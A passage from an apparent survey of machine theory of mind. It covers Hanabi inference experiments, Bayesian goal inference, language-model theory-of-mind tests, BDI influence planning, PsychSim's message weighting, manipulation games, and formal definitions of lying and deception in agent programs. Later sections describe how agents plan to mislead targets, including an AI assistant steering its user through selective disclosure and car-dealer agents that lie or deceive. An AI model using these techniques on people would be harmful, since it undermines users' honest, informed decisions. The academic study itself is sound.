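1. **Change perspective.** Cathy saves her own beliefs and replaces them with her estimate of Alice's, using rules about what Alice can see.
2. **Explain the action.** She looks for facts that, together with the team's playing strategy, would have led Alice to give this hint. The hint makes sense if the card is playable, which means that it is a red 4.
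3. **Check the explanation.** She discards any explanation that contradicts the rules of the game or what she takes Alice to believe.
4. **Return.** She restores her own beliefs, checks the explanation against them as well, and stores it if it adds anything.

Alice told Cathy only the colour, and Cathy has worked out the number.

Sometimes several explanations remain possible. A player may know that a card is a 3 and infer from a teammate's move that it is either blue or white. TomAbd stores that at least one of these must be true. By default, it then acts only if it would choose the same action under every remaining possibility. If both the blue and the white stacks have reached 2, the player can safely play the card without knowing its colour.

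TomAbd takes another player's perspective by calculating that player's beliefs when it needs them, so it doesn't have to keep a tree of models up to date. It can repeat the procedure for higher orders of theory of mind, although the Hanabi test used only first-order theory of mind.

The test compared teams that used the abduction procedure with teams that had it switched off. Both followed the same playing strategy, and for each team size they played 500 games with the same 500 shuffles of the deck.

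| Players | Score with inference | Score without | Average gain | Points per hint with inference | Points per hint without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.61 | 14.57 | 27% | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 17.97 | 12.52 | 45% | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 16.50 | 11.23 | 49% | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 14.42 | 9.23 | 59% | 0.62 | 0.33 |

All these differences were statistically significant. A player who takes hints literally needs two to identify a card fully, one for colour and one for number, which gives 0.5 points per hint. Teams with inference did better than that on average, and teams without it did worse.

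The researchers also estimated how much of the score came from inference. They measured information by how far it changed a player's probabilities for each hidden card. Information from abduction made up 15 to 19% of the total, depending on team size, but accounted for 28 to 38% of the points. To get the second figure, they calculated how many points a team without inference earned per unit of information and applied that rate to the ordinary information in the matching game with inference. They credited abduction with the remaining points. This assumes that ordinary information is worth the same in both games, which may not be true.

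The strategy and the shuffles were the same, so the overall gain in score can be credited to the inference procedure with some confidence, though the test doesn't separate the effect of the change of perspective from that of the abduction. The setting also made it easy to infer what other players were thinking. Every player was a TomAbd agent with the same strategy, so a modeller's rules about its teammates were correct by construction, and each player announced its action before taking it so that the others could reason about it. Montes and colleagues point out that the observed agent need not be a BDI agent, but the modeller still needs rules that describe how that agent chooses its actions. Each inference took hundreds of milliseconds. The scores were well below the 24.6 that the best Hanabi programs had reached by then, but the researchers had used only beginners' conventions because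 they were testing the inference, not trying to build the strongest player.

### Weighing the explanations

TomAbd's default version lists the explanations that fit an action but does not rank them by likelihood. The modeller can rank them with Bayes' rule. It gives each combination of goal and belief a starting probability, multiplies it by the probability that the combination would produce the observed action, and divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to 1.

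Suppose A wants either coffee (probability 0.6) or tea (0.4). Two rooms hold one drink each. A believes either that coffee is in the north room and tea in the south (0.7), or the reverse (0.3). What A wants does not affect what it believes about the rooms. With probability 0.9, A walks towards the room where it thinks the drink it wants is, and with probability 0.1 it walks towards the other room. The modeller sees A walk north.

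| A wants | A believes | Before | Chance of walking north | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | coffee is north | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 0.9 | 0.378 | 0.71 |
| coffee | tea is north | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.03 |
| tea | coffee is north | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | 0.1 | 0.028 | 0.05 |
| tea | tea is north | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | 0.9 | 0.108 | 0.20 |

The products add up to 0.532, and dividing each one by that total gives the last column. The probability that A wants coffee has risen from 0.6 to 0.74. There is still a 0.20 probability that A wants tea and believes tea is in the north room.

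Watching A walk north again would not establish whether A wants tea. The first and last rows both give a 0.9 chance of walking north, so the first remains 3.5 times as likely as the last however often A does it. If A walked north a hundred times without learning what was in either room, the probability of the two middle rows would become negligible, but the probability that A wants tea would still be about 0.22.

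To separate the goal from the belief, the modeller needs an observation whose probability differs between the two rows. Suppose A reaches the north room, finds coffee there, and turns round to go south. A now knows where both drinks are. If A again has a 0.9 probability of heading for the drink it wants, the probability that it wants coffee falls from 0.74 to 0.24. The most likely explanation, with probability 0.60, is now that A wanted tea and had been wrong about where the tea was.

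### When the inference goes wrong

A modeller can easily assume that its target knows what it knows. Suppose the modeller has looked in both rooms and knows that coffee is in the north one. If it assumes that A knows this too and sees A walk north, it will calculate a 0.93 probability that A wants coffee. If A believes the reverse, redoing the calculation with A's actual belief gives 0.14. The sign of this error is that predictions fail mostly when the modeller and the target have had different information, and in the direction of the modeller's own beliefs. One safeguard is to require the modeller to identify how the target could have learned each fact the modeller attributes to it. This would not help with a target that has the same information but reasons differently.

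A different problem arises when the target's real plan is missing from the modeller's library. Rao and Murray's agent keeps waiting for the actions it expects, so they suggest a time limit, but a timeout is ambiguous because the target may not have started yet. In the Bayesian calculation, the problem is harder to notice because the probabilities of the listed goals still add up to 1. If A went north to make a phone call, the modeller would still conclude that A probably wanted coffee. The modeller can detect the error only when A does something that every listed explanation makes unlikely, such as leaving without a drink. Including "some other goal" among the possibilities would make the modeller less confident from the start.

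The target may also act to mislead. If A knows it is being watched and walks north whatever it wants, its action carries no information about its goal, and the probability that it wants coffee should stay at 0.6. Dias and colleagues built a Werewolf that exploits the other players' inferences in a similar way. Those players stop suspecting anyone who accuses a person they already suspect, so the Werewolf "lays low" by joining existing accusations, deliberately matching their model of an innocent player.

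Behaviour that the target can't easily control, or facts that come out later, may expose the deception. In this game, eliminated players reveal who they were, and a rule makes the others suspect anyone who accused an innocent player in the previous round. Checking a target's messages against past observations, as PsychSim's agents do, is another partial defence.

### How well language models answer test questions

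Language models can attribute beliefs and desires to people in a written story without a programmer supplying visibility rules or a plan library. *Understanding Large Language Models*, a 2026 overview, cites a result in which GPT-4 solved about as many false-belief tasks as six-year-old children, but it also describes failures when researchers altered the tasks. In one variation, the container is a transparent bag, so a person looking at it can see what is inside regardless of the label. The overview suggests that this inference may be harder for a model that has learned about transparent bags only from text.

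Researchers have since written stories designed to make language models fail. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such test, which reduced the accuracy of GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B to slightly above chance. According to *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026), most researchers who have studied the question are sceptical that language models have a theory of mind. *Understanding Mental States to Guide Social Influence in Multi-Person Group Dialogue* (2026) summarises literature finding that models still perform worse than people and that their high scores may come from shortcuts.

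A shortcut is hard to detect from a single score, so Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, compared GPT-4o's answers to two versions of a problem with the same logic. In the first, a character called Jason stands beside a closed box, with a covered basket about fifty steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. The researchers told GPT-4o what Jason liked, what he believed was in each container and what was really there, then asked which one he would open, for all 243 combinations. In the second version, the character chooses between a film that starts in five minutes and one that starts in ninety, with film genres replacing the fruit and waiting replacing walking.

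In both versions, GPT-4o's predictions matched those of a program that combined beliefs, desires and costs better than they matched simpler programs that left some of these out. Taken alone, this would suggest that GPT-4o understood how beliefs and desires lead to actions. But its answers in one version were a poor guide to its answers in the other:

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two versions |
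|---|---|
| The character's action | 0.48 |
| The character's beliefs, given the action | 0.78 |
| The character's desires, given the action | 0.18 |
| Beliefs and desires together, given the action | 0.39 |

A model that applied the same reasoning to both versions would have correlations close to 1. These figures measure consistency, not accuracy, because a model could make the same mistakes in both. Even so, an inference about desires is unreliable if it changes when the scenario is about films instead of fruit.

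Muchovej and colleagues also found little consistency between the actions GPT-4o predicted and the mental states it inferred. In the coffee example, a modeller uses the same probabilities to predict where A will go and to work out why A went there. GPT-4o's predictions and explanations did not fit together in this way, so it could predict an action correctly and still explain it wrongly.

The researchers ran these tests in November 2024 on a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. The results may not hold for the much stronger models of 2026, but the method applies to any model.

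### Whether the models use what they infer

A correct answer about someone's mind is useful only if the model acts on it. *Position* (2024), which argues that current theory-of-mind tests are broken, distinguishes literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what another agent will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to that behavior. In rock-paper-scissors, a model that correctly predicts rock and then plays scissors has literal but not functional theory of mind. The paper reports that language models can do well on either measure and badly on the other, even in simple games with very simple partners.

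Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, tested whether higher scores on story questions lead to better conversations. They applied four methods that raise such scores to GPT-4o and the small model Llama-3.1-8B. Two methods were based on prompts and two on further training, though they could not apply one of the training methods to GPT-4o. The models then held simulated conversations with users.

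None of the methods produced a statistically significant improvement on tasks with a definite goal, such as solving maths problems, writing code or editing a document. On a set of questions that users worked through with the model, GPT-4o scored 83.18 without the methods and 83.43 with the best of them. The Llama model did slightly worse with each of the four methods. This may be partly because a user who wants an equation solved has usually said so, and the model gains little from inferring anything further.

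Emotional support and counselling depend more on what the user hasn't said, and the methods did help GPT-4o with these tasks. The gains were small. On one counselling test, where the top scores were about 7.5, the largest overall improvement for either model was 0.21 points. Both training methods also made the Llama model significantly worse on safety and ethics ratings. When Gong and colleagues asked 100 people to talk to the models and rank their replies, the improvements were often too slight for them to notice.

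Hanabi tests more directly whether players can use an inference, because a player who misreads a hint loses points. *Are LLMs Generalist Hanabi Agents?* reports on 17 language models in teams of two to five. The strongest averaged more than 15 points out of 25, while experienced human players and programs built for the game consistently scored above 20. The models' prompt set out deductions about the cards for them, so the 15-point score overstates how much they inferred unaided. That score is close to TomAbd's range of 14 to 19, but the two experiments differ too much for a direct comparison.

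*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) describes a small model that came close to the scores of strong commercial reasoning models in the game Hanabi after training on recorded games and ratings of individual moves. The paper also reports that the training carried over to other cooperative tasks. But a model can learn from thousands of rated moves that a certain hint usually means "play this card", and respond correctly without working out what the other player believed. A tester could check for this by pairing the model with a partner who uses hints differently and seeing whether it adapts.

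## Planning actions that change another agent's behaviour

To plan how to influence its target, a modeller starts with an action it wants the target to take or avoid, finds the mental states that action depends on, and looks for something it can do to change one of them. The predator and prey simulation by Bosse and colleagues has an explicit rule for each of these steps and adds very little to an ordinary BDI agent.

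### The predator's rules

The predator has one rule for its desire, one for its intention and one for its action:

```
belief(not(prey_surrounded))                    →  desire(eat)
desire(eat)      ∧  belief(not(prey_aggressive))  →  intention(kill)
intention(kill)  ∧  belief(not(prey_runs_fast))   →  performs(kill)
```

The predator wants to eat a prey animal if it believes the animal is alone, intends to kill it if it also believes the animal is weak, and attacks if it believes the animal is slow. The rules for intention and action are the two general BDI rules applied to this case.

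The first simulation pairs the predator with a prey that does nothing. The predator observes the prey at time 1, has its beliefs at time 2, wants to eat the prey at time 3, intends to kill it at time 4 and kills it at time 5. The predator has no theory of mind, so it never considers what the prey might believe or want.

### The prey's model of the predator

The prey knows how the predator's mental states depend on one another. It stores this knowledge as eight beliefs of the form "X depends on Y". In the list below, every belief, desire, intention and observation is the predator's:

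```
depends_on( performs(kill),      intention(kill) )
depends_on( performs(kill),      not(belief(prey_runs_fast)) )
depends_on( intention(kill),     desire(eat) )
depends_on( intention(kill),     not(belief(prey_aggressive)) )
depends_on( desire(eat),         not(belief(prey_surrounded)) )
depends_on( belief(prey_runs_fast),   observes(prey_runs_fast) )
depends_on( belief(prey_aggressive),  observes(prey_aggressive) )
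depends_on( belief(prey_surrounded),  observes(prey_surrounded) )
```

An entry such as `believes(b, p)` in a Jason belief base records that the target `b` currently believes `p`. A prey agent's model of a predator can use a different kind of entry, which records the conditions under which the predator would form a belief, a desire or an intention. The prey can therefore use these entries before it knows anything about a particular predator's mental state.

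The prey's list does not match the predator's rules exactly. The predator attacks only if it believes that the prey is *not* fast, but the prey's list requires only that the predator does not believe the prey *is* fast. A predator with no opinion about the prey's speed would not attack, but under the prey's list it might, so the prey is more cautious than it needs to be. The prey also assumes that a predator that sees it run will stop believing that it is slow. A predator that kept its old belief would still attack under its own rule.

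### From a desire to an action

To get from these beliefs to a plan, the prey needs a way to turn a desire about the predator's behaviour into a desire about something it can affect. Bosse and colleagues call this desire refinement and give four rules for it:

```
desire(X)       ∧  belief(depends_on(X, Y))        →  desire(Y)
desire(X)       ∧  belief(depends_on(X, not(Y)))   →  desire(not(Y))
desire(not(X))  ∧  belief(depends_on(X, Y))        →  desire(not(Y))
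desire(not(X))  ∧  belief(depends_on(X, not(Y)))   →  desire(Y)
```

All four rules express the same idea. If X cannot happen without Y, an agent that wants X should want Y, and an agent that wants to prevent X can do so by preventing Y. The other two rules cover cases in which X depends on something being absent.

The prey's only initial desire is that the predator does not kill it. One line of reasoning from that desire runs as follows:

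1. The prey desires that the predator does not kill it.
2. It believes that killing depends on the predator not believing that the prey runs fast. It therefore desires that the predator *does* believe this.
3. It believes that this belief depends on what the predator observes. It therefore desires that the predator observes it running fast.
4. It believes that the predator is a reasonable distance away, which gives it a reason to run. It forms the intention to run.
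5. It believes that no obstacle blocks its escape route, which gives it the opportunity. It runs.
6. The predator observes the prey running and believes that it is fast. The predator's condition for attacking no longer holds.

Only the refinement in steps 2 and 3 is specific to influencing another agent. In steps 4 and 5, the prey applies the ordinary BDI rules to its own desires, as the household robot does when it decides to water the fern. A programmer could therefore turn a BDI agent that predicts others into one that influences them by adding four short rules and a desire about another agent's behaviour.

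The same procedure produces two more plans, because the prey can also interfere with the predator's intention or with its desire:

| What the prey wants the predator to observe | What this prevents | The prey's action | Its reason | Its opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prey has other animals around it | The desire to eat | Call for help | The predator is noticing the prey's gaze | Other animals are nearby |
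| The prey is aggressive | The intention to kill | Show aggression | The predator is noticing the prey's gestures | The predator is about to attack |
| The prey runs fast | The killing itself | Run | The predator is a reasonable distance away | No obstacle blocks the escape route |

Two of the three reasons concern the predator's attention, since a display that the predator misses cannot change its beliefs. In real life, running would also take the prey out of reach. The predator's rules leave this out: whether it kills depends on what it believes about the prey's speed, and the actual speed makes no difference. A slow animal that looked fast would be safe, and a fast one that the predator took for slow would die. The plan therefore works equally well with a misleading display, although in the simulation everything the predator comes to believe is true. (Whether this conduct is manipulation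 in the objectionable sense depends on the definition.)

### Preventing an action and bringing one about

An action that depends on several conditions is easier to prevent than to bring about. If the predator needs three beliefs before it will kill, the prey only has to remove one of them:

```
kill      requires   alone  AND  weak  AND  slow
no kill   requires   not alone  OR  not weak  OR  not slow
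```

An agent that wanted the predator to attack, such as a bird luring it away from a nest, would need the predator to hold all three beliefs. Suppose the modeller can change each belief with a probability of 0.7, independently of the others. If it tries to change all three, the probability of preventing the attack is 1 − 0.3³, or about 0.97, because one success is enough. The probability of creating all three beliefs in a predator that holds none of them is 0.7³, or about 0.34. The difference is smaller if the predator already holds some of the beliefs, because the modeller only has to create the missing ones.

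Bringing about an action also takes more knowledge than preventing one. A `depends_on` belief identifies a necessary condition, but even a long list of necessary conditions may not be sufficient. Suppose the second program in the house wants the robot to water the fern and makes sure the robot believes that the soil is dry and the can is full. The robot may still do nothing because its battery is low, a condition the program did not know about. If the program wanted to stop the robot instead, knowing one necessary condition would be enough.

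Prevention fails when the target has another way to do the same thing. If the robot can also use a hose, persuading it that the can is empty no longer keeps the fern dry. A `depends_on` belief that treats the can as necessary for watering in general is then false, although watering with the can still depends on it. The program has to rule out both methods or change something they share, such as the robot's belief that the soil is dry. The more alternatives a target has, the harder an outcome is to prevent and the easier it is to bring about, because only one of them has to succeed.

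### What the simulation leaves out

The prey in the published run calls for help, shows aggression and runs, although one of these would have been enough. Bosse and colleagues describe this as a rather extreme case and say that the prey could take fewer actions in other runs. The prey takes all three actions because the refinement rules apply to every `depends_on` belief that fits, so it ends up wanting to remove every necessary condition of the attack. An agent trying to bring about an action does need to address every necessary condition, but removing one is enough to prevent the action. To avoid unnecessary actions, the prey would need to compare the effort and chance of success of each measure and commit to one.

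The prey also gets a head start. In the run without a theory of mind, the predator kills the prey at time 5. In the run with one, the prey wants the predator to see its aggressive display by time 3 and intends to give the display at time 4, but the predator does not observe it until time 8. The prey survives because this run leaves out the first three states of the world from the earlier run. Bosse and colleagues acknowledge that if those states were present, the predator would strike before the prey could influence it. They suggest changing the timing of the rules, which specify how long a condition must last, how long its effect takes to appear and how long the effect lasts. The simulation therefore shows that the prey can find a plan, but not that it can do so before the predator attacks.

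The simulation offers almost no evidence about whether real animals reason like this. Bosse and colleagues took the scenario from the philosopher Radu Bogdan's 1997 book *Interpreting Minds*, which imagines an animal that wants to rest and another that wants to eat it. Bogdan suggests that evolution favours prey that can counter a predator by threat or deception, and so favours the ability to identify the predator's desires and predict its behaviour. The simulated prey behaves as Bogdan describes, and Bosse and colleagues count this as a positive validation, though only relative to the literature on which they based the model. They call empirical validation "a difficult issue". An animal that ran whenever it saw a predator, without representing the predator's mind, would also run in this scenario. An observer could distinguish the two by changing what the predator can see. An animal that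 reasoned like the simulated prey would not make an aggressive display if the predator was looking away.

Bosse and colleagues also wrote the predator's rules and the prey's beliefs about them, so the prey started with a nearly correct model without having to learn it. Someone has to provide such a model for every new kind of target. In the report *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) cite this work among the explicit, recursive implementations of theory of mind, and note that specifying models of partners has historically taken substantial engineering. They expect language models to help by proposing the knowledge that programmers used to write by hand, but think the proposals will still need validation. If a proposed `depends_on` belief is wrong, a planner could change a belief that has no effect on the target's action.

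### PsychSim: predicting reactions and weighing messages

Agents in PsychSim, a social simulation tool that David Pynadath and Stacy Marsella described in 2005, do compare their options. Bosse and colleagues list an earlier account of PsychSim as related work and leave the detailed comparison to their companion paper, *A Two-Level BDI-Agent Model for Theory of Mind*. The main difference is that the prey reasons backwards from the outcome it wants to an action that would produce it, while a PsychSim agent reasons forwards from each action it could take.

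According to *Operationalizing Theories of Theory of Mind* (Gurney, Marsella and colleagues, 2021), each PsychSim agent has a full decision-making model of itself and of the other agents around it. These models are POMDPs, the probabilistic models described earlier. For each possible action, the agent predicts how the others would react, how it would respond, and so on for a limited number of steps. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward. PsychSim implements simulation theory, because an agent predicts the others' reactions by applying its own decision procedure to the beliefs and rewards it attributes to them.

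Pynadath and Marsella illustrated the tool with a school bullying scenario whose characters include a bully, a victim, an onlooker and a teacher. Suppose the teacher tells the bully, "I will punish anyone who laughs at the victim." The numbers below are invented to show how the mechanism works.

The bully gets a small reward from feeling powerful (0.5) and a large one when the onlooker laughs (3). He also expects a one-in-four chance of a punishment worth −4, which lowers his expected reward by 1. Leaving the victim alone is worth 0.

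| What the bully expects if he picks on the victim | Before the message | After accepting it |
|---|---|---|
| He feels powerful | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| The onlooker laughs | +3.0 | 0 |
| The teacher may punish him | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | −0.5 |

The message leads the bully to predict that the onlooker will keep quiet to avoid trouble, but it does not change the punishment the bully expects for himself. To plan this, the teacher needs a second-order theory of mind, because she has to predict that the bully will believe that the onlooker believes she will punish laughter.

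The message works only if the bully looks far enough ahead. If he considered only his own action, he would expect a reward of 0.5 both before and after the message and would still pick on the victim. If he looked much further ahead than the teacher assumes, he might predict that she will stop enforcing the rule within a week. The teacher therefore needs a good estimate of how many steps ahead the bully looks, as well as of what he believes and wants.

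None of this happens unless the bully accepts the message. Bosse and colleagues' predator believes whatever it observes, but a PsychSim agent decides whether to believe what another agent tells it. It adds up five factors, each with a weight:

```
score(message) =  w1 × consistency
                + w2 × self-interest
                + w3 × speaker's self-interest
                + w4 × trust
                + w5 × support
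```

Consistency is how well the message fits what the receiver has already observed. Self-interest is what the receiver stands to gain by accepting the message. The speaker's self-interest counts against the message, because a speaker who benefits from being believed has a motive to say it whether or not it is true. Trust reflects how truthful the receiver thinks the speaker is, and support reflects whether the speaker has been on the receiver's side.

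Suppose that all five weights are 1, that the scores already have the appropriate signs, and that the bully accepts any message with a total above 0. He might score the teacher's warning, and the same warning about the teacher from the victim, like this:

| Factor | From the teacher | From the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Self-interest | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Speaker's self-interest | −0.4 | −0.8 |
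| Trust | +0.3 | 0 |
| Support | −0.1 | 0 |
| Total | +0.1 | −0.5 |

The bully has seen the teacher punish laughter before, so the warning fits his experience equally well whether the victim or the teacher gives it. But the victim has more to gain from the warning, and the bully doesn't particularly trust him, so he ignores the victim and believes the teacher. Anyone planning to influence the bully would therefore have to consider who gives the warning as well as what it says.

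Adding the factors also lets a high score on one make up for a low score on another. If the bully trusted the teacher completely (+1) and saw her as an ally (+0.5), he would accept her warning even if it conflicted with what he had seen (−0.5), since the total would be +0.3. A modeller that knew this could first build trust and then send a message that its target would otherwise reject. A receiver that rejected every message below some minimum consistency would be harder to influence this way, but it would also reject true but unexpected messages.

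### Simplified models of the target

Running a full POMDP for every other agent would take too long, so PsychSim's models of others are usually simpler than the ones the agents use for their own decisions. Gurney and colleagues explain that the designer can leave out variables that have little or no effect on the *modeller's* expected reward. This makes the models faster but less certain, and PsychSim usually compensates by replacing strict maximization with a softmax function. Instead of predicting that the target will always take its best option, the function gives better options a higher probability:

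```
P(action) = e^U(action) / sum of e^U over all available actions
```

U is the reward that the target expects, and e is about 2.718. A designer can also multiply U by a constant to make the choice more or less sensitive to differences in reward. With strict maximization, the teacher would predict that the bully is certain to pick on the victim before the message and certain not to afterwards. With softmax, the predicted probability that he does so falls from 0.92 to 0.38. The message still helps, but it may not be enough, so the teacher has a reason to prepare another measure.

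When an agent plans to influence another, a model that leaves out variables that do not affect the modeller can miss harms to the other agent. Suppose the warning would make the onlooker lose his friends, and the teacher's own rewards do not depend on his friendships. The simplified model can omit them, and planning with it would then not count their loss as a harm. The model would still predict the behaviour that the teacher cares about, so checking its accuracy would not reveal the omission. A designer who wanted the teacher to take such harms into account would have to make her rewards depend on them.

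PsychSim agents also interpret all behaviour as an attempt to maximize some reward. Even if a target acts at random, the modeller will assign probabilities to its available goal-driven explanations according to how well each fits. It can add explanations when none fits well enough, but until it does, it may plan an influence that depends on motives the target does not have. For example, if the bully lashes out from habit, a warning about laughter could change his expectations but not his behaviour.

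### When the target asks why

The bully discounts a message if the speaker would benefit from it, but he does not work out what the speaker is planning. *An Agent Framework for Manipulation Games* (Torres, 2021) considers targets that do work this out. In a manipulation game, players have hidden goals and exchange information to influence one another's reasoning. Torres had computer role-playing games in mind and cites the board game Diplomacy as a classic example. Each agent assumes that the others all react to new information by first drawing conclusions from it, then reconsidering what everyone involved is trying to achieve, and then revising their plans.

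A modeller that wants to influence another agent can simulate this procedure and look for gaps in the target's reasoning or plans that a message could fill. For example, suppose the target, A, wants to catch a killer and believes that whoever has the knife is the killer. If the modeller tells A, truthfully or not, that B has the knife, A will conclude that B is the killer and plan accordingly.

The effect of a message is harder to predict when the listener asks why the speaker sent it. The speaker then has to simulate how the listener would infer the speaker's goal from what the listener believes about the speaker. Physical actions raise the same difficulty. An open door suggests that someone ran through it, but someone may have left it open to create that impression. Bosse and colleagues' predator sees the prey run and believes that the prey is fast, without asking whether the prey wanted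 it to see this.

Torres's main example shows how an agent can exploit a target that asks such questions. Aisha and Bo Yang are officers under the same commander, Chinira. Aisha has hidden a magical object in the common room of Bo Yang's squad and wants to retrieve it unseen. She is free to enter the room, but at least one of his soldiers is always there. Bo Yang despises Chinira and believes she cares only about promoting herself.

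Aisha never asks Bo Yang to leave. Her plan has two conversations:

1. **Aisha talks to Chinira.** She reports that an approaching enemy squad includes a spirit, which a ritual from a certain book can defeat. Her source is Deepak, who is unreliable, but she leaves this out. Chinira believes her because her past reports have been accurate. Chinira decides to fetch the book from some ruins with her own squad, and asks Aisha to tell Bo Yang to stay in the garrison.
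2. **Aisha talks to Bo Yang.** This time she mentions that the report of a spirit comes from Deepak. She then passes on the order to stay, making it clear that it comes from Chinira but not how Chinira reached her decision.

Bo Yang doubts that there is a spirit, so he looks for another explanation of the order. He concludes that Chinira wants to keep him in the garrison while she wins the glory. Staying would make him lose face, and going for the book would bring him into conflict with her, so he takes his soldiers out to fight the approaching enemy, leaving their barracks empty for several days.

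Aisha's plan depends on Bo Yang's attempt to work out someone else's motives. He might suspect a plot to get him out of the city, but he considers Aisha loyal and could not pursue the suspicion without a long investigation. Chinira's supposed selfishness explains the order immediately. Torres describes Bo Yang's view of Chinira's motives as wrong, and says that his earlier dealings with Aisha helped to strengthen it.

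The important difference between the two conversations is whether Aisha names her source. Bo Yang doubts the report because Aisha names Deepak, while Chinira trusts it because Aisha leaves him out. More generally, Mirsky and colleagues point out that selective disclosure can change someone's decision even if every disclosed fact is true. They apply this to a personal AI assistant with access to its user's calendar and email, which might steer the user's decisions by choosing what to present. To capture this kind of influence, a log would need to record what the assistant left out and which decision the omission affected, as well as whether each statement was true.

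Plans this indirect are fragile. Aisha needs Chinira to believe the report, go for the book herself and send the order, and she needs Bo Yang to doubt the report, blame Chinira's ambition and choose to fight. If each of these six steps had a 0.9 probability of going as planned, the plan would succeed only about 53% of the time. Torres builds a similar loss of confidence into the agents' reasoning. The agents store each belief with a rough level of plausibility. Rounding pushes uncertain results towards an even chance, and agents drop the results that reach it. Torres expects this to limit how far ahead agents reason, because predictions several steps away are more likely to be dropped.

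Some parts of manipulation games already exist in software. In Ian Horswill's experimental game MKULTRA (2018), which Torres credits as an inspiration, the player solves puzzles by inserting beliefs into other characters' minds. Torres wanted to add beliefs about beliefs, more indirect influence through the target's own planning and goal recognition, and sources whose reliability agents reassess as they learn more. But the 2021 framework was largely a proposal. Torres had not implemented action planning or all of the reasoning about actions, gave no definite procedure for deciding whether to accept a new belief, and only identified existing algorithms that might handle goal recognition. Torres left prototypes for later papers, so Aisha's scheme is a worked example rather than a plan generated by a program.

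## When the plan is to create a false belief

In Torres's example, Aisha misleads her commander by leaving out the name of an unreliable source. Whether that counts as a lie, a deception or neither depends on what Aisha believes about the spirit and what she expects Chinira to conclude. A program that plans its messages can store both the belief and the expectation, so a programmer can define different kinds of dishonesty precisely.

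### Lies, bullshit and deception

Panisson, Sarkadi and colleagues (2018), in *Lies, Bullshit, and Deception in Agent-Oriented Programming Languages*, programmed a car dealer that could be dishonest in more than one way. Suppose a buyer asks the dealer whether a car is safe:

| | What the dealer believes | What the dealer says |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | The car is unsafe | "It's safe" |
| Bullshit | It has no idea | "It's safe" |
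| Deception | The car is unsafe | Whatever it expects will make the buyer conclude that the car is safe |

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt introduced "bullshit" as a technical term. As Caminada explains in *Truth, Lies and Bullshit*, a liar knows that the statement is untrue, while a bullshitter doesn't know enough to say whether it is true. To deceive, the dealer might say truthfully that the car passed its last inspection but not mention that it has crashed since. In the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI*, edited by Castagna, Mosca and colleagues (2020), Ştefan Sarkadi writes that lying and bullshitting differ from deception because they do not require a theory of mind. The dealer can say "it's safe" without any idea of how buyers think, but to choose a misleading truth, it must predict what the buyer will infer.

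In *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, Heidenreich (2016) compared logicians' definitions with the conditions that most philosophers accept. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false and intends the listener to believe. It is still a lie if the listener sees through it. Deception doesn't require a statement, but it has to succeed, and the target's false belief must result from evidence the deceiver supplied. Heidenreich's example is an estate agent who dresses like an expert. If the customer believes the agent is an expert only because a friend said so, the agent has not deceived the customer.

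With B for "believes" and I for "intends", three of the definitions that Heidenreich reviews are:

```
a lies to b about p:          says(a, b, p)   ∧ B_a ¬p  ∧ I_a B_b p
a bullshits about p:          says(a, p)      ∧ ¬B_a p  ∧ ¬B_a ¬p
a withholds ¬p from b:        ¬says(a, b, ¬p) ∧ B_a ¬p  ∧ I_a B_b p
```

The definition of lying meets all the philosophers' conditions. Heidenreich found no definition of deception that did. Each of the best ones missed a condition or added an unnecessary one. One left out the intention to deceive, another the evidence, and a third allowed deception only through statements. *A formal account of dishonesty*, by Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, also defines half-truths and compares the categories.

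Heidenreich reports that Chiaki Sakama ranks telling the truth first among an agent's options, followed by withholding information, bullshitting, and lying. The ranking is practical, because a program that lies has to remember what it has told each partner so that it doesn't contradict itself later. A program that deceives using only true statements avoids much of this work.

### Two early simulations

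Cristiano Castelfranchi and Fiorella de Rosis were among the first to simulate deceptive agents. *Deceiving in GOLEM* (Castelfranchi, Falcone and de Rosis, 1998) describes deception used, in the words of its subtitle, to "strategically pilfer help". An agent that can do a task alone can get help by convincing a willing helper that it can't. Other agents may find this claim hard to check because it concerns the deceiver's abilities rather than the world they all see.

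Castelfranchi predicted in *Why Computers Will (Necessarily) Deceive Us and Each Other* that some agents would deceive for good reasons as well as malicious ones. For example, an information system might mislead an unauthorized user to protect confidential data.

*Can Computers Deliberately Deceive?* (De Rosis, Carofiglio and colleagues, 2003) represents agents' mental states with probabilities. Its simulator, Mouth of Truth, tried out deceptive strategies in a simplified version of Alan Turing's Imitation Game. In the original 1950 game, a man and a woman answer an interrogator's written questions, and the man tries to make the interrogator mistake him for the woman. He gains nothing by writing "I am the woman", since she will write the same. A lie about a related fact, such as the length of his hair, may work better.

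A calculation with invented numbers shows why. The interrogator starts with a probability of 0.5 that a player is the woman, and thinks 80% of women and 20% of men have long hair. If the player claims long hair and the interrogator believes it, the probability rises to 0.8. But if the interrogator expects a man in this game to claim long hair every time and a woman to answer honestly, the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.44, because a man is more likely to make the claim.

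The liar therefore needs to know how the interrogator decides what to believe. In De Rosis and colleagues' method, a sender planning a message considers the receiver's criteria for believing it, including how plausible the content is and how informed the source seems. An evaluation study supported the method but also led them to revise part of it.

### The dealer simulates the buyer

Panisson and colleagues' dealer was certain of its model of the buyer and did not simulate how the buyer would respond to different answers. Sarkadi and colleagues added uncertainty and simulation in their 2019 model, which also introduced the Jason predicates described earlier. In their car-sale example, the deceiver, Donald, believes that a car is unsafe and that the questioner, Ivan, should not buy it, but wants Ivan to believe that he should. Donald knows that Ivan will conclude this if Ivan believes the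 car is safe.

Ivan asks whether the car is safe, and the exchange runs as follows:

1. Donald simulates answering "no". He assumes that Ivan would believe him and predicts that Ivan would have no reason to buy.
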